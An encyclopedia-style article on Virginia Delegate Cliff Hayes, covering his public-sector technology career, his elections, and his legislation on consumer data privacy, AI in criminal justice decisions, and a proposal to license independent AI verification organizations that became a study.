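# Cliff Hayes: Technology Career and Service in the Virginia House of Delegates

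## Technology career, election and district

Clifton Eugene "Cliff" Hayes Jr. is a Democratic member of the Virginia House of Delegates, the lower chamber of the state's General Assembly. He has served since November 2016 and represents District 91, which covers parts of Chesapeake and Portsmouth, cities in the Hampton Roads region of southeastern Virginia. He has also spent most of his career managing computer systems for local public bodies, mainly sheriffs' offices and a jail. He chairs the House committee that hears most technology bills and has written AI bills, including a 2025 law on AI tools in criminal justice.

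### The House of Delegates and the path of a bill

The Virginia General Assembly describes itself in its guide for students and constituents as a "citizen legislature", meaning that most members have a full-time occupation besides lawmaking. The House has 100 delegates. Each represents about 80,000 people, serves a two-year term and earns $17,640 a year. The regular session opens in January and lasts 60 days in even-numbered years. In odd-numbered years the limit is 30 days, but legislators usually extend the session to about 46.

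Ideas for bills come from legislators, constituents, state agencies or businesses, and the legislature's drafting office turns them into legal text. The member who introduces a bill and leads it through the process is its chief patron. In the House, the Speaker then sends the bill to a committee, whose chair decides which bills go on the agenda. This gives the chair a good deal of power, because a bill that never reaches the agenda normally goes no further. At the hearing, the chief patron explains the bill, and experts and members of the public may speak. The committee can report the bill to the full House, refer it to another committee, vote it down or never act on it. Members can also propose a substitute, which replaces the bill's entire text. In even-numbered years, they can continue a bill, which postpones it to the next year's session.

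The House reads a bill three times, on separate days. It announces the bill at the first reading, debates it and considers amendments at the second, and takes a recorded vote at the third. The 40-member Senate then follows much the same procedure. If the two chambers disagree on the text, a conference committee, usually of three members from each, tries to settle the differences. According to the Virginia General Assembly's *How Bills Become Laws* page, the governor can then sign the bill, return it with amendments, veto it, or let it become law unsigned. A two-thirds vote of both chambers overrides a veto. Most new laws take effect on July 1.

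### Training

Hayes studied computer information systems at Norfolk State University, a historically Black public university in the city next to Chesapeake. The Virginia House of Delegates Clerk's biography, *C. E. (Cliff) Hayes Jr*, dates his bachelor's degree to 1991, but BallotReady's voter-guide profile, *C. "Cliff" E. Hayes Jr*, gives 1990.

Hayes completed the rest of his formal training in mid-career. He earned a Harvard certificate on innovation in government through information technology in 2008 and a master's degree in management, focused on business administration, from Cambridge College in 2010. He went through Carnegie Mellon University's Chief Information Officer Institute in 2012 and earned a cybersecurity certificate from MIT in 2016. The Clerk also lists a 2013 certification as a chief information officer from the Federal CIO Institute.

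Judging by their titles, these courses covered running and protecting an institution's computer systems, and none covered artificial intelligence. Two of his memberships are more closely related to his later legislation: the International Association of Privacy Professionals, for people who work in data protection, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias and other harms from AI. The Clerk gives no dates for either membership, so they cannot show whether his interest in AI came before his legislative work on it.

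### Three decades in public-sector technology

In the late 1980s, Hayes worked for the city of Suffolk, just west of Chesapeake, according to the Suffolk News-Herald's *Hayes wins 77th primary* (2016). His published biographies contain little about the years from 1991 to 1999. Ballotpedia's *Cliff Hayes* entry lists two undated jobs that may belong to that period, neither of them obviously in technology. He was an accounting technician for Landmark Communications, a media company in Norfolk, and he worked in the office of Chesapeake's Commissioner of the Revenue, the elected official who assesses local taxes.

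The dates of Hayes's career are firmer from 1999 on, and BallotReady lists them most fully. He joined the Chesapeake Sheriff's Office that year as a systems analyst, a role that generally involves working out what computer systems an organization needs and how to provide them. He became the office's information systems manager in 2003 and stayed until 2015. Virginia sheriffs are elected under the state constitution and do not answer to the city manager, so the office was a separate employer from the city government on whose council Hayes later sat. He also taught information technology at Tidewater Community College as a part-time adjunct from 1999 to 2003, and headed his own technology company, Hayes & Associates, on the side from 2012 to 2020.

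BallotReady lists no public employment for Hayes between 2015 and 2017, but two jobs in Norfolk seem to fill that gap. The Suffolk News-Herald reported in August 2016 that he worked in information technology at Norfolk Public Schools. Ballotpedia also lists him, without dates, as chief information officer and technology director of the Norfolk Sheriff's Office. A chief information officer oversees all of an organization's technology, including purchasing and data security. Hayes held that title again from 2017 to 2022 at the Hampton Roads Regional Jail Authority, which ran a jail shared by several cities in the region.

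Just after the November 2022 election, the local television station WTKR reported in *Here are the new faces joining city government in Portsmouth* that the city manager, Tonya Chapman, had announced hiring Hayes as the city's chief information officer at a salary of $131,000. The salary is more than seven times what the state pays a delegate.

In 2026, the *Cliff Hayes* profile from the Virginia Public Access Project (VPAP), a nonprofit that tracks money and elections in state politics, still listed him as a public employee at the Norfolk Sheriff's Office. That entry is almost certainly out of date. Branch Politics' *Cliff Hayes*, a 2023 voter guide, already described the Norfolk job as past and the Portsmouth job as current, and BallotReady dates the Portsmouth job from 2022 onward.

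Sources differ on how long Hayes has worked in technology management. *Standing together for a better 91st house district*, a page on his campaign site, gives over 30 years, while Norfolk State University's *Cliff Hayes* profile gives over 25. His dated technology jobs go back to 1999, and the first with "manager" in its title to 2003, so the larger figure relies on work from the 1990s that the public biographies barely describe. It is much clearer what kind of institution he worked for. By the time he carried the 2025 law on AI in criminal justice, he had spent about two decades on the technology staff of sheriffs and a regional jail.

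### From city council to the House

Hayes entered politics while working at the Chesapeake Sheriff's Office. He won a seat on the Chesapeake City Council in 2004 and a second term in 2008, when he finished first among 15 candidates for five citywide seats. VPAP's *Cliff Hayes* page lists 10,625 votes for him in that race, 161 more than the runner-up. All 15 candidates ran as independents. In 2012 he chose not to seek a third term.

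Hayes later singled out pensions from his council record. In an interview for the Suffolk News-Herald's *Two Dems run for 77th* (2016), given as a candidate days before a vote, he said that he had led the effort to make Chesapeake the first locality in Virginia to raise retirement pay for public safety workers.

Hayes's chance at a House seat came from a chain of vacancies. In May 2016, Norfolk elected State Senator Kenneth Alexander mayor. Lionell Spruill Sr., who had represented House District 77 for 22 years, ran for Alexander's Senate seat and won the Democratic nomination on July 9 with 68 percent of the vote. Leonard Colvin of the New Journal and Guide reported in *Spruill Pulls Victory In 5th Senate District Primary* that Spruill confirmed at his victory party that he would back Hayes as his successor.

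The Democrats picked their nominee for Spruill's old seat on August 16 in a "firehouse primary", a vote run by the party with few polling places and short hours. Voting was open from 3 to 7 p.m. at one site in Suffolk and one in Chesapeake. Hayes faced LeOtis Williams, a Suffolk businessman known for giving away thousands of turkeys before Thanksgiving. Williams wanted a $15 minimum wage, and Hayes campaigned on public safety, economic development, education, transportation and affordable housing. The newspaper did not list technology, the field Hayes worked in, among his priorities.

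Hayes won the primary by 556 votes to 469. This effectively decided the seat, because the district was mostly Democratic and Republicans were not expected to field a candidate, as the New Journal and Guide noted in *Hayes Wins 77th District Primary In Close Race* (2016). Hayes was unopposed on the November 8 ballot and received 27,116 of 27,973 votes, according to the Virginia Department of Elections' *2016 House of Delegates General Election District 77*. About a fifth of his votes came from Suffolk.

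He has won every election since, as the results from VPAP show:

| Year | District | Opponent on the ballot | Votes for Hayes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (special) | 77 | None | 27,116 | 96.9% |
| 2017 | 77 | Jeff Staples (Green) | 16,483 | 82.6% |
| 2019 | 77 | None | 14,108 | 91.4% |
| 2021 | 77 | Geoffrey Burke (Republican) | 16,135 | 61.1% |
| 2023 | 91 | Elijah Colon (Republican) | 13,310 | 70.4% |

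When Hayes ran unopposed, write-in candidates received the remaining few percent of the vote. The 2021 race was the closest of these elections and the first in which he faced a Republican on the ballot, Burke, who received 10,201 votes. Hayes ran unopposed again in 2025, for a term that lasts until January 2028.

The Virginia House of Delegates dates the start of Hayes's service to November 22, 2016, while some online accounts give January 10, 2017. The November date is better because Hayes won a special election to fill an unexpired term, so he did not have to wait for a new term to start. November 22 is two weeks after that election. The Clerk also lists him as a member for 2016, with no committee seats until the following year. The January date probably comes from the opening of his first regular session on January 11, 2017.

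### Why his district number changed

Hayes moved from District 77 to District 91 because Virginia replaced its whole map. A redistricting commission was supposed to draw new lines after the 2020 census, but it missed its legal deadlines, so the job passed to the Supreme Court of Virginia. State law required the court to work with two special masters, outside experts chosen from the political parties' nominees. According to Loyola Law School's *In re Decennial Redistricting* (2021), the court appointed Bernard Grofman and Sean Trende on November 19, 2021. In a press release, the Supreme Court of Virginia (2021) said it had told them to draw the maps without regard to party.

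The court unanimously approved the new maps on December 28, 2021. Its *Final Order Establishing Voting Districts for the Senate of Virginia* (2021), which also covers the House, barred further use of the old districts in regular elections. Hayes had won another term under the old map eight weeks earlier, so he continued to represent District 77 through the 2022 and 2023 sessions. He won District 91 in November 2023, in the first regular House election under the new map, and began representing it on January 10, 2024.

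The Clerk describes his old district, for every year from 2016 to 2023, as parts of Chesapeake and Suffolk, and his new one as parts of Chesapeake and Portsmouth, the city that had hired him about a year before the election. But Suffolk's part of the old district had apparently been removed well before the court's new map, and the Clerk seems to have carried the original boundaries forward. Suffolk gave him 5,415 votes in 2016 but none in 2019, when 14,072 of his votes came from Chesapeake and 36 from Virginia Beach, according to VPAP's *House of Delegates District 77* (2019). In 2021, Chesapeake supplied all but 28 of his 16,135 votes, according to VPAP's *Election Results* (2021).

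District 77 is now in the Richmond area. VPAP's *House of Delegates District 77* page warns that earlier versions of the district have no relation to the current boundaries, so listings that follow the number can mislead. Hayes ran again from Chesapeake under a new number, but Ballotpedia lists Michael Jones, a Democrat, as his successor in District 77, and Hayes as the successor to Aijalon Cordoza, a Republican, in District 91. This can look as if Hayes left his seat and won one from the other party. VPAP similarly lists him as a "member since 2024" and, in the same line, credits him with ten years of service.

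## Technology committees and the path to AI

Hayes sat on no technology committee in his first three regular sessions. Since then he has chaired the House Committee on Communications, Technology and Innovation (the technology committee) in two separate periods. The Virginia House of Delegates Clerk lists his assignments up to 2025, and a newer Virginia House of Delegates listing adds those for 2026:

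| Sessions | House majority | Technology committee | Other committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Republican | Not a member | Counties, Cities and Towns; Health, Welfare and Institutions |
| 2018–2019 | Republican | Not a member | Appropriations; Counties, Cities and Towns; Health, Welfare and Institutions |
| 2020–2021 | Democratic | Chair | Appropriations; Health, Welfare and Institutions |
| 2022 | Republican | Not a member | Appropriations; Health, Welfare and Institutions |
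| 2023 | Republican | Not a member | Appropriations; Commerce and Energy; Health, Welfare and Institutions |
| 2024–2026 | Democratic | Chair | Appropriations; Health and Human Services; Rules |

The gap coincides with Republican control of the House, which the party won in November 2021 and lost to Democrats two years later. The Speaker, who comes from the majority party, appoints the members and chairs of House committees, which explains why Hayes lost the chair. It does not fully explain why he left the committee, because Democrats still held nine of its 19 seats in 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *Science and Technology Committee, Virginia House* page. He stayed under both parties on Appropriations, which writes the House's version of the state budget.

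A chair sets the agenda and decides whether a bill goes to a subcommittee first or straight to the full committee. The Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026) for February 23 lists four Senate bills that no subcommittee had heard, including one on AI in classrooms and one on health insurers' use of AI. Hayes also sits on both of the committee's subcommittees, so he can take part at that stage. He still has only one vote on a bill, like any other member.

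In 2026, Hayes also chairs the Appropriations subcommittee on general government and capital outlay and sits on the Rules subcommittee on studies. A technology bill that costs money, or a proposal to study a technology before regulating it, can therefore come before him a second time.

### The Consumer Data Protection Act

Hayes's first major technology law was the Consumer Data Protection Act of 2021, which governs how businesses handle personal data. VPAP's *HB2307* (2021) lists him as chief patron of the House version. Senator David Marsden, a Fairfax Democrat, carried the matching Senate bill. According to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act Work Group 2021 Final Report* (2021), Hayes said drafting began in January 2020, the month he first became chair of the technology committee. The model was a Washington State privacy bill that failed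 to pass.

Hayes introduced the bill on January 20, 2021. His committee proposed a substitute five days later, as the Virginia House of Delegates' *House Bill No. 2307* (2021) shows. The House passed the bill 89 to 9 on January 29, the legal blog Byte Back (2021) reported. Governor Ralph Northam signed it on March 2, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2307* (2021) page, and it took effect on January 1, 2023. Virginia was the second state, after California, to pass a general privacy law.

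The act covers companies that do business in Virginia and handle the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers. The threshold falls to 25,000 for companies that make more than half of their gross revenue from selling personal data. *Artificial Intelligence* (Palissery, 2024), a study for the legislature, lists the exemptions, which include state government, banks, nonprofits, universities and health care organizations covered by federal privacy rules. Local governments, where Hayes had worked for most of his career, are also exempt.

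Consumers can ask a company whether it holds data about them, and can see, correct, delete or get a copy of that data. They can also tell it to stop selling their data or using it for targeted advertising. The company has 45 days to respond. It also needs consent before it processes sensitive data.

The act also lets consumers opt out of profiling that contributes to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as whether they get housing, insurance or health care. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person, such as their health, finances or behavior. This covers software that scores people for these decisions, whether or not its maker calls it AI. Companies that profile consumers must also weigh the benefits against the risks in an assessment, which the Attorney General can demand during an investigation. Hayes had thus carried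 a law that reached some automated decisions well before he wrote a bill about AI. But the exemption for banks alone removes many lending decisions, and consumers have to know about the profiling before they can opt out.

The main criticism of the act was that only the Attorney General can enforce it, so consumers cannot sue companies that break it, Insurance Journal (2021) reported. Hayes defended this arrangement to the work group he chaired, which the legislature had set up to review the act. He said the act had passed where similar bills in other states had failed because it gave enforcement to the Attorney General and left out facial recognition. He said provisions on facial recognition had helped to defeat the Washington bill.

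This answer explains the strategy but does not show that consumers have enough protection without lawsuits, and the work group heard evidence that supported the critics. Samuel Towell, a deputy attorney general, said that the act gave consumers no way to recover their actual damages and that suing under other laws often cost too much to be practical. He also said enforcement funding was far too low. The act gave companies 30 days to fix a violation before facing penalties, a provision known as the right to cure. Maureen Mahoney of Consumer Reports asked the group to phase out the right to cure and to make companies honor a browser setting that opts a user out everywhere at once.

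The work group's final report listed both of Mahoney's ideas for consideration. It also suggested letting the Attorney General pursue damages when consumers were harmed, and paying for two attorneys and two other staff from the general budget. The act had relied on a special fund filled by penalties, which would have had little money at the start. A draft substitute for the Virginia House of Delegates' *House Bill No. 714* (2022), with Hayes as patron, proposed repealing the section that created the fund.

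Hayes has also pointed to the act's influence in other states. According to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *2023 Final Report* (2023), he told members that 11 states, including Colorado, Connecticut and Texas, had passed comparable laws since 2021. Drafters in Washington State presumably deserve some of the credit, since Virginia had adapted their text.

### The Joint Commission on Technology and Science

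The work group belonged to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a permanent study body that Hayes also chairs. The Code of Virginia's *Chapter 11. Joint Commission on Technology and Science* gives it 12 members. The Speaker appoints seven delegates, in proportion to party strength, and the Senate's Rules Committee appoints five senators. JCOTS studies technology, evaluates existing and proposed laws and recommends legislation, but it cannot pass or block bills. It can set up advisory committees of outside experts.

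Hayes probably became chair of the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) in 2020. Its annual report (2019) lists Senator John Cosgrove, a Republican, as chair and does not include Hayes among the members. JCOTS elects its chair in even-numbered years, and Hayes held the post by the spring of 2021. He kept it while he was off the technology committee. The JCOTS *2022 Final Report* (2022) records that members confirmed him for another term in August 2022. Republicans controlled the House at the time, but Democrats controlled the Senate and held seven of the 12 JCOTS seats.

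Members re-elected him as chair in May 2024, according to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Meeting Summary* (2024). The commission's *JCOTS Full Commission Meeting* (2026) lists the next election on the agenda for May 6, 2026. The JCOTS agendas for June 3 and August 5 still list him as chair, so members almost certainly re-elected him.

For more than 20 years, JCOTS had no staff of its own and relied on the legislature's drafting office. Hayes's 2024 bill let it hire an executive director and other employees. Governor Glenn Youngkin signed the bill on April 8, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1199* (2024) page. JCOTS hired Jodi Kuhn as executive director that September, and Kira Allmann started as chief policy analyst in November.

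Chairing both bodies also let Hayes move a question from one to the other. In 2024, the technology committee continued a Senate bill that would have barred social media platforms from showing "addictive" feeds to children without a parent's consent. That May, Hayes asked the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) to study the idea. In November, its members voted unanimously to recommend the bill, according to the commission's *Annual Report of Activities* (2024).

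### The 2024 AI study

The AI study began as a bill from Senator Lashrecse Aird, a Democrat. The Senate's version would have set rules for AI in public bodies and created a state commission on AI. The version that passed only required JCOTS to study both ideas. The study was to cover how public bodies should buy and monitor AI systems, and how they could keep those systems from unlawfully discriminating.

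Hayes chaired the full commission but did not sit on the AI subcommittee, which held the detailed discussions. Senator Adam Ebbin chaired the subcommittee, and the other members were Aird and Delegates Michelle Lopes Maldonado and Anne Ferrell Tata. Gates Palissery, a Virginia Tech doctoral student who had spent the summer as a policy fellow in Aird's office, wrote the study.

Part of the study is a primer for legislators. Palissery explains, for example, how a program that has seen only golden retrievers labeled "dog" could mistake a corgi for a cat, and warns that the same weakness can cause facial recognition to identify the wrong person. The study then compares laws in other states and describes the policy that VITA, the agency that sets standards for state government technology, published in June 2024. The policy requires agencies to register AI systems, get approval for them, and disclose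 when AI plays a part in a decision. It also prohibits agencies from making decisions with systems whose workings are opaque.

It was harder to establish which AI systems public bodies used. Bob Osmond, VITA's chief information officer, told the subcommittee that he knew of no executive agency developing high-risk AI. But several other speakers said they could not reliably tell which of their software packages contained AI.

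Palissery offered the legislature four options:

- write VITA's policy into law, as a minimum standard for all public bodies that use AI
- create an advisory committee of legislators and outside experts
- regulate public and private uses of AI according to their risk, leaving tools such as spell checkers alone
- require companies to get consumers' consent before using their data

The last option would have reversed the approach of Hayes's privacy act, which allows most uses of consumers' data unless they object. Palissery argued that many people do not know they have the right to object or are unable to use it. No state with a privacy law had yet made consent the general rule.

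On December 3, 2024, the full commission endorsed Aird's revised bill on high-risk AI in public bodies and a bill on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. Two of Maldonado's bills, one on synthetic media and one on private developers of high-risk AI, did not yet have final texts, so the commission endorsed them in concept.

That vote did not include a fifth proposal, Delegate Jackie Glass's request that the subcommittee consider statewide rules for police use of generative AI and machine learning. Police representatives had raised concerns about their limited resources. Hayes sponsored his own bill on AI in criminal justice at the next session.

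The Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) continued to work on AI in 2025. Its research topics that year included chatbots and AI in medicine, and its *Reports* page lists 2025 studies of bills on AI labeling and algorithmic pricing.

### How Hayes came to AI

JCOTS discussed AI before Hayes became a member. In August 2019 Aird, then a delegate, warned the commission about unconscious bias in AI systems. Members then discussed facial recognition errors with dark-skinned faces, including in police lineups.

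Hayes soon took up police use of facial recognition, which he had kept out of the privacy act, and by 2021 he was chairing an advisory committee on it for the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). According to the JCOTS *2021 Final Report* (2021), the committee put its options on hold because Aird had introduced a bill to stop police from buying or using the technology without explicit permission in law. This is the earliest clear sign of Hayes working on an AI system as a legislator, and it concerned law enforcement, the field in which he had managed computer systems.

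Hayes's colleagues did more than he did to bring generative AI before the commission. Ebbin asked staff to research deepfakes in 2023, and Aird's bill led to the 2024 study. Hayes's own requests in this period were for studies of ransomware (2022) and addictive feeds. He seems to have come to AI mainly through the issues of personal data and police technology.

When he introduced the privacy bill, Hayes said that consumers "should have the right to know what is being collected about them", Insurance Journal reported. He was talking about data, but the same principle may have led him to AI. His years in sheriffs' offices are another plausible influence, though both links are inferences. He belongs to the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which fits with his work on the privacy act, and to the Algorithmic Justice League, which grew out of research on how facial recognition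 systems misread darker faces and fits with his work on that technology.

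## His bills on AI in criminal justice and on independent AI checks

Hayes filed House Bill 1642 (HB 1642) on January 3, 2025, a month after JCOTS settled its AI recommendations for that year's session. The bill concerned criminal justice risk assessments, which estimate, for example, how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Courts can use these estimates when deciding whether to release someone before trial, what sentence to impose or whether to end probation. Four other delegates joined Hayes as patrons. The bill went to the House Committee for Courts of Justice, where he had no seat, so he could not use his powers as a chair to advance it.

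### How the criminal justice bill changed

The first version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) required a "qualified human decision maker" to review and approve an AI recommendation before anyone used it, even as one consideration among several. Decisions on pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole could not rely solely on AI unless someone documented this review. The record had to include the recommendation and the reason for accepting, changing or rejecting it.

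The House committee dropped both the advance review and the written record. Under its substitute of January 17, published by the Virginia General Assembly, an AI recommendation could inform a decision but could not be the "sole basis" for it, and a human had to make the final decision. The committee also extended the bill to prosecution, adjudication (deciding the case), correctional supervision and rehabilitation, but left sentencing off the new list. The bill now covered decisions made inside jails, including the kind whose computer systems Hayes had managed.

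In February, the Senate committee added sentencing back to the bill. Its substitute left each decision to the judge or other official already responsible for it. It kept the ban on decisions based solely on AI output and allowed people to challenge the use of a tool or its output in any way the law permitted.

Governor Glenn Youngkin returned the bill on March 24 with two changes. He replaced the ban on decisions based solely on AI with a ban on decisions made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". He also narrowed the right to challenge, which still covered a tool's recommendations and predictions but no longer mentioned the use of the tool itself. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025), a staff summary for legislators, describes the second change as removing the requirement that the use of a tool be open to challenge. The enacted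 text keeps a right to challenge, although the summary could easily be read to mean that none survived.

| Version (2025) | Human role | Limit on relying on AI | Written reasons | Open to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, January 3 | Approves AI output before use | Not solely, unless someone documents the review | Yes | Not mentioned |
| House substitute, January 17 | Makes the final decision | Not the sole basis | No | Not mentioned |
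| Senate substitute, February 12 | Responsible official decides | Not solely on AI output | No | The tool and its output |
| Enacted, April 2 | Responsible official decides, with a human involved | None | No | The output only |

Every earlier version of the bill had given a human the decision or the power to approve the AI's advice. The amendment mainly removed the limit on how far that person could rely on the AI. *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025), published in the National Court Reporters Association's magazine, The JCR, nevertheless presented human oversight as the governor's recommendation. The association, which represents people who transcribe court hearings, had lobbied the governor's office on the bill.

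The bill met almost no opposition. One delegate voted against the Senate's version. On April 2, the House accepted Governor Youngkin's changes 96 to 0 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1642* (2025). The law, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 637* (2025), took effect on July 1. Youngkin had vetoed another AI bill, HB 2094, saying existing guardrails could already address concerns such as discrimination and privacy.

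### What the law means at a bail hearing

The law is now section 19.2-11.14 of the state code. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) defines such a tool as "any machine-based system or algorithm" that analyzes data and generates recommendations or predictions. This covers machine learning, but it seems broad enough to cover a simple formula that adds up points for age and past convictions. The section applies to decisions on:

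- pretrial detention or release
- prosecution, adjudication and sentencing
- probation and parole
- correctional supervision and rehabilitation

The list does not include police decisions about whom to investigate or arrest. The law therefore does not seem to cover a facial recognition match that leads officers to a suspect, at least until the case reaches a prosecutor.

Suppose a judge at a bail hearing receives a report in which software rates the defendant as high risk. The law requires the judge to make the decision, so a court could not automatically detain everyone who scores above a certain level. But the judge can give the score as much weight as she likes, and this law does not require her to explain how much it counted. The law also does not require anyone to tell the defendant about the score, explain how the software works, or test it for accuracy and bias.

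The law therefore does not stop a judge from adopting the score. If she detains the defendant solely because of it, a human has still been involved in the decision. A defense lawyer could argue that a judge who always follows the software has not really made the decision herself, but this would be hard to prove without written reasons.

The Senate's version would have given the lawyer a better argument, because it banned decisions based solely on the score, but a judge could probably have met that test by mentioning one other fact about the case. Hayes's original requirement of a written rationale was the stronger safeguard because it would have left a record for the defense to examine, though a judge could still have agreed with the software.

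The defense can still object to the score, for example by arguing that it is unreliable, but only if the lawyer knows there was one. The law allows only challenges "permitted by law", which suggests that it preserves existing objections and creates no new ones.

Hayes gave Michael Pope of Virginia Public Radio two descriptions of the bill, the first of which fits the final law well. In *How should Virginia courtrooms handle artificial intelligence?*, Pope quotes him as saying that these decisions would never be made "with AI tools without human intervention". In the same story, the Republican Senate leader, Ryan McDougle, compared the danger to the film *Minority Report*, in which the authorities act on predictions of what people will do.

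The second description overstates what the law does. Pope reports in *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* that, as legislators were accepting the governor's changes, Hayes said the bill would prevent "over-reliance" on tools that often have biases and lack transparency. The law specifies who must make decisions, but it doesn't limit reliance on the tools or directly address bias or transparency. The votes may have been unanimous partly because the bill, by then, required no new paperwork from courts and nothing from the companies that sell the software.

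### A license to check AI systems

Hayes's far more ambitious 2026 bill, HB 797, would have had the state license private experts, known as independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check whether AI systems met standards for preventing personal injury and property damage. Senator Angelia Williams Graves, a Norfolk Democrat, sponsored a matching bill, SB 384.

The model comes from the idea of "regulatory markets", in which private bodies compete to oversee companies and the government oversees those bodies. The scholar Gillian Hadfield, one of the idea's main proponents, gave the keynote at a February 2026 workshop on IVOs organized by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes IVOs as an "outcomes and market-based approach".

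As introduced, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) set out a scheme that would have worked like this:

1. **Application.** An organization sends VITA, the state's technology agency, a plan. It names the risks it wants to check, proposes an acceptable level for each, and explains how it will measure them. It also says what AI companies must do to reduce the risks and how it will audit them.
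2. **License.** VITA can license the applicant if it is independent of the AI industry and its plan is adequate. If the plan deals adequately with only some of the risks, the license covers only those.
3. **Verification.** The IVO assesses AI systems and keeps monitoring the ones it verifies. It must withdraw verification if a company does not meet its requirements, cooperate with monitoring, follow its governance policies or fix problems.
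4. **Reporting.** Each year, the IVO sends VITA its overall results, a list of verified systems and any significant new risks it has noticed. VITA publishes the report with sensitive material removed.
5. **Revocation.** VITA must revoke the license if the plan was misleading, the IVO seriously departs from it, the IVO loses its independence or its methods become obsolete. It must also do so if a verified system causes the kind of harm that the checks were meant to prevent. VITA can give the IVO a chance to fix the problem first.

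For example, an applicant might want to check whether chatbots encourage self-harm. It could propose a limit of one dangerous reply per 10,000 test conversations, and explain how it would run the tests and look for incidents after release. VITA would then decide whether the limit and tests were good enough. If so, the license would cover self-harm but not other risks, such as accidents caused by AI in cars.

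The legislature would not have had to write technical standards into law, and an IVO could have updated its tests as the technology changed. But the applicants and VITA would have had to decide how much risk was acceptable, which was the hardest question.

The bill gave companies no legal benefit, such as protection from lawsuits, for passing the checks. They would have needed another reason to pay for them, perhaps demand from customers or insurers.

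### Independence and the advisory council

IVOs would have had to report their sources of funding and revenue and audit whether their boards were independent enough of the AI industry. The bill did not specify who would pay for the checks, and it did not explicitly stop an IVO from charging the companies it assessed. VITA's chief information officer would have had to write regulations to resolve such conflicts of interest.

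An Artificial Intelligence Safety Advisory Council of up to 12 people would have helped VITA license and audit IVOs. Stricter rules would have barred its members from working for a company that developed or deployed AI, or from owning a stake in one if AI was a significant part of its business. After leaving the council, they would have had to wait a year before working for an AI firm or an IVO.

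### What the House changed

On February 2, Hayes's technology committee voted 18 to 4 to approve a substitute that explicitly made verification optional for developers and deployers. The original bill had required IVOs to hold a license, but it had not required AI companies to use an IVO.

The committee also gave VITA more control. An IVO could change its plan, but it would have to tell VITA about any important change, and VITA would have 180 days to object. If VITA rejected the change, the IVO would have to consider whether to recheck systems it had already verified. The Attorney General or a representative would also join the advisory council as a voting member.

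A week later, the Appropriations Committee made changes that mostly protected the state. Its substitute kept verification voluntary and made clear that VITA did not have to license anyone. It barred lawsuits against the state, VITA and the council over their work on the scheme, and exempted them from liability for harm caused by any AI system, verified or not. The state would also defend council members and VITA staff who acted in good faith. These protections did not cover IVOs or AI companies.

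The same substitute let VITA accept gifts and other private funds to run the scheme, without limiting who could give them. AI companies could apparently have helped fund the agency that licensed their checkers, which fits poorly with the bill's emphasis on independence. The House passed the bill 79 to 19 on February 16.

### Supporters, opponents and Fathom

Fathom lobbied for the bill. According to Citizen Portal, a site that publishes machine-generated reports of public meetings, Ross Grogg of Kemper Consulting spoke for Fathom at the House subcommittee hearing. He praised the plan for real-time oversight by experts and said Fathom was pursuing similar approaches in other states.

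The bill also uses Fathom's term for these organizations and follows the model Fathom promotes, so Fathom probably supplied at least the idea, though there is no direct evidence that it drafted the text. In a statement after the signing, Fathom (2026) said that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations, including from the leading AI companies. It presented IVOs as an alternative both to "command and control" regulation and to letting the industry police itself.

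Technology trade groups opposed the bill. Citizen Portal reports that TechNet and the Information Technology Industry Council, among others, warned that it would raise compliance costs, create a patchwork of state standards, and duplicate the work of international standards bodies. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, called the bill's requirements "broad" and "mandatory" in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 01/28/2026 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026).

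The technology committee's substitute largely resolved the complaint that the scheme was mandatory. It also weakened the complaint about costs, since a company could avoid them by not taking part, though costs could still rise if customers or insurers came to expect verification. The objection about duplication is harder to dismiss, because the bill let each IVO propose its own measures of risk without requiring a common standard.

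Hayes told the subcommittee that VITA could approve several IVOs. Competition might encourage better and cheaper checks, but it could also let developers choose the IVO with the easiest tests. VITA's review of each plan was the main protection against this. The rule on revoking licenses would have applied only after a verified system had caused harm.

### How the bill became a study

The Senate had begun to turn away from licensing before the House voted. On February 4, its Finance and Appropriations Committee proposed replacing the text of the matching bill with an order for JCOTS to study licensing (Virginia General Assembly, *Senate Bill No. 384*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Senate's technology committee proposed the same change to Hayes's bill in a substitute published by the Virginia General Assembly.

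The most likely reasons are cost and doubts about VITA's capacity, since a budget committee made the first change and the study has to examine both. Hayes was cautious that month about how fast Virginia should move on AI, saying in VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) that it was not always best for a state to be first.

The Senate passed the study version 40 to 0 on March 9, and the House accepted it 84 to 14 the next day, according to PRIA's *Joint Commission on Technology and Science; artificial intelligence; independent verification organizations* (2026). Both votes were for a study, though Fathom cited them as evidence of bipartisan support for new ways of governing AI. The House was the only full chamber to vote on the licensing scheme, and 19 delegates opposed it.

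Governor Abigail Spanberger signed both bills. Hayes's HB 797 became Chapter 425 of the 2026 laws, and its Senate companion, SB 384, became the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*. Both direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) to do the same study.

The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) lists what JCOTS must consider:

- the nature and size of the risks from AI used in Virginia
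- whether there are ways to measure those risks
- existing standards for reducing them
- how people currently judge whether such measures work
- what other states do
- what a framework for IVOs would cost

If JCOTS recommends a framework, it must also consider whether licensing is feasible and whether VITA or another agency could manage it. The law set a deadline of November 1, 2026, and requires JCOTS to report to the chairs of four committees. Hayes chairs one of those committees and also leads JCOTS, which conducts the study.

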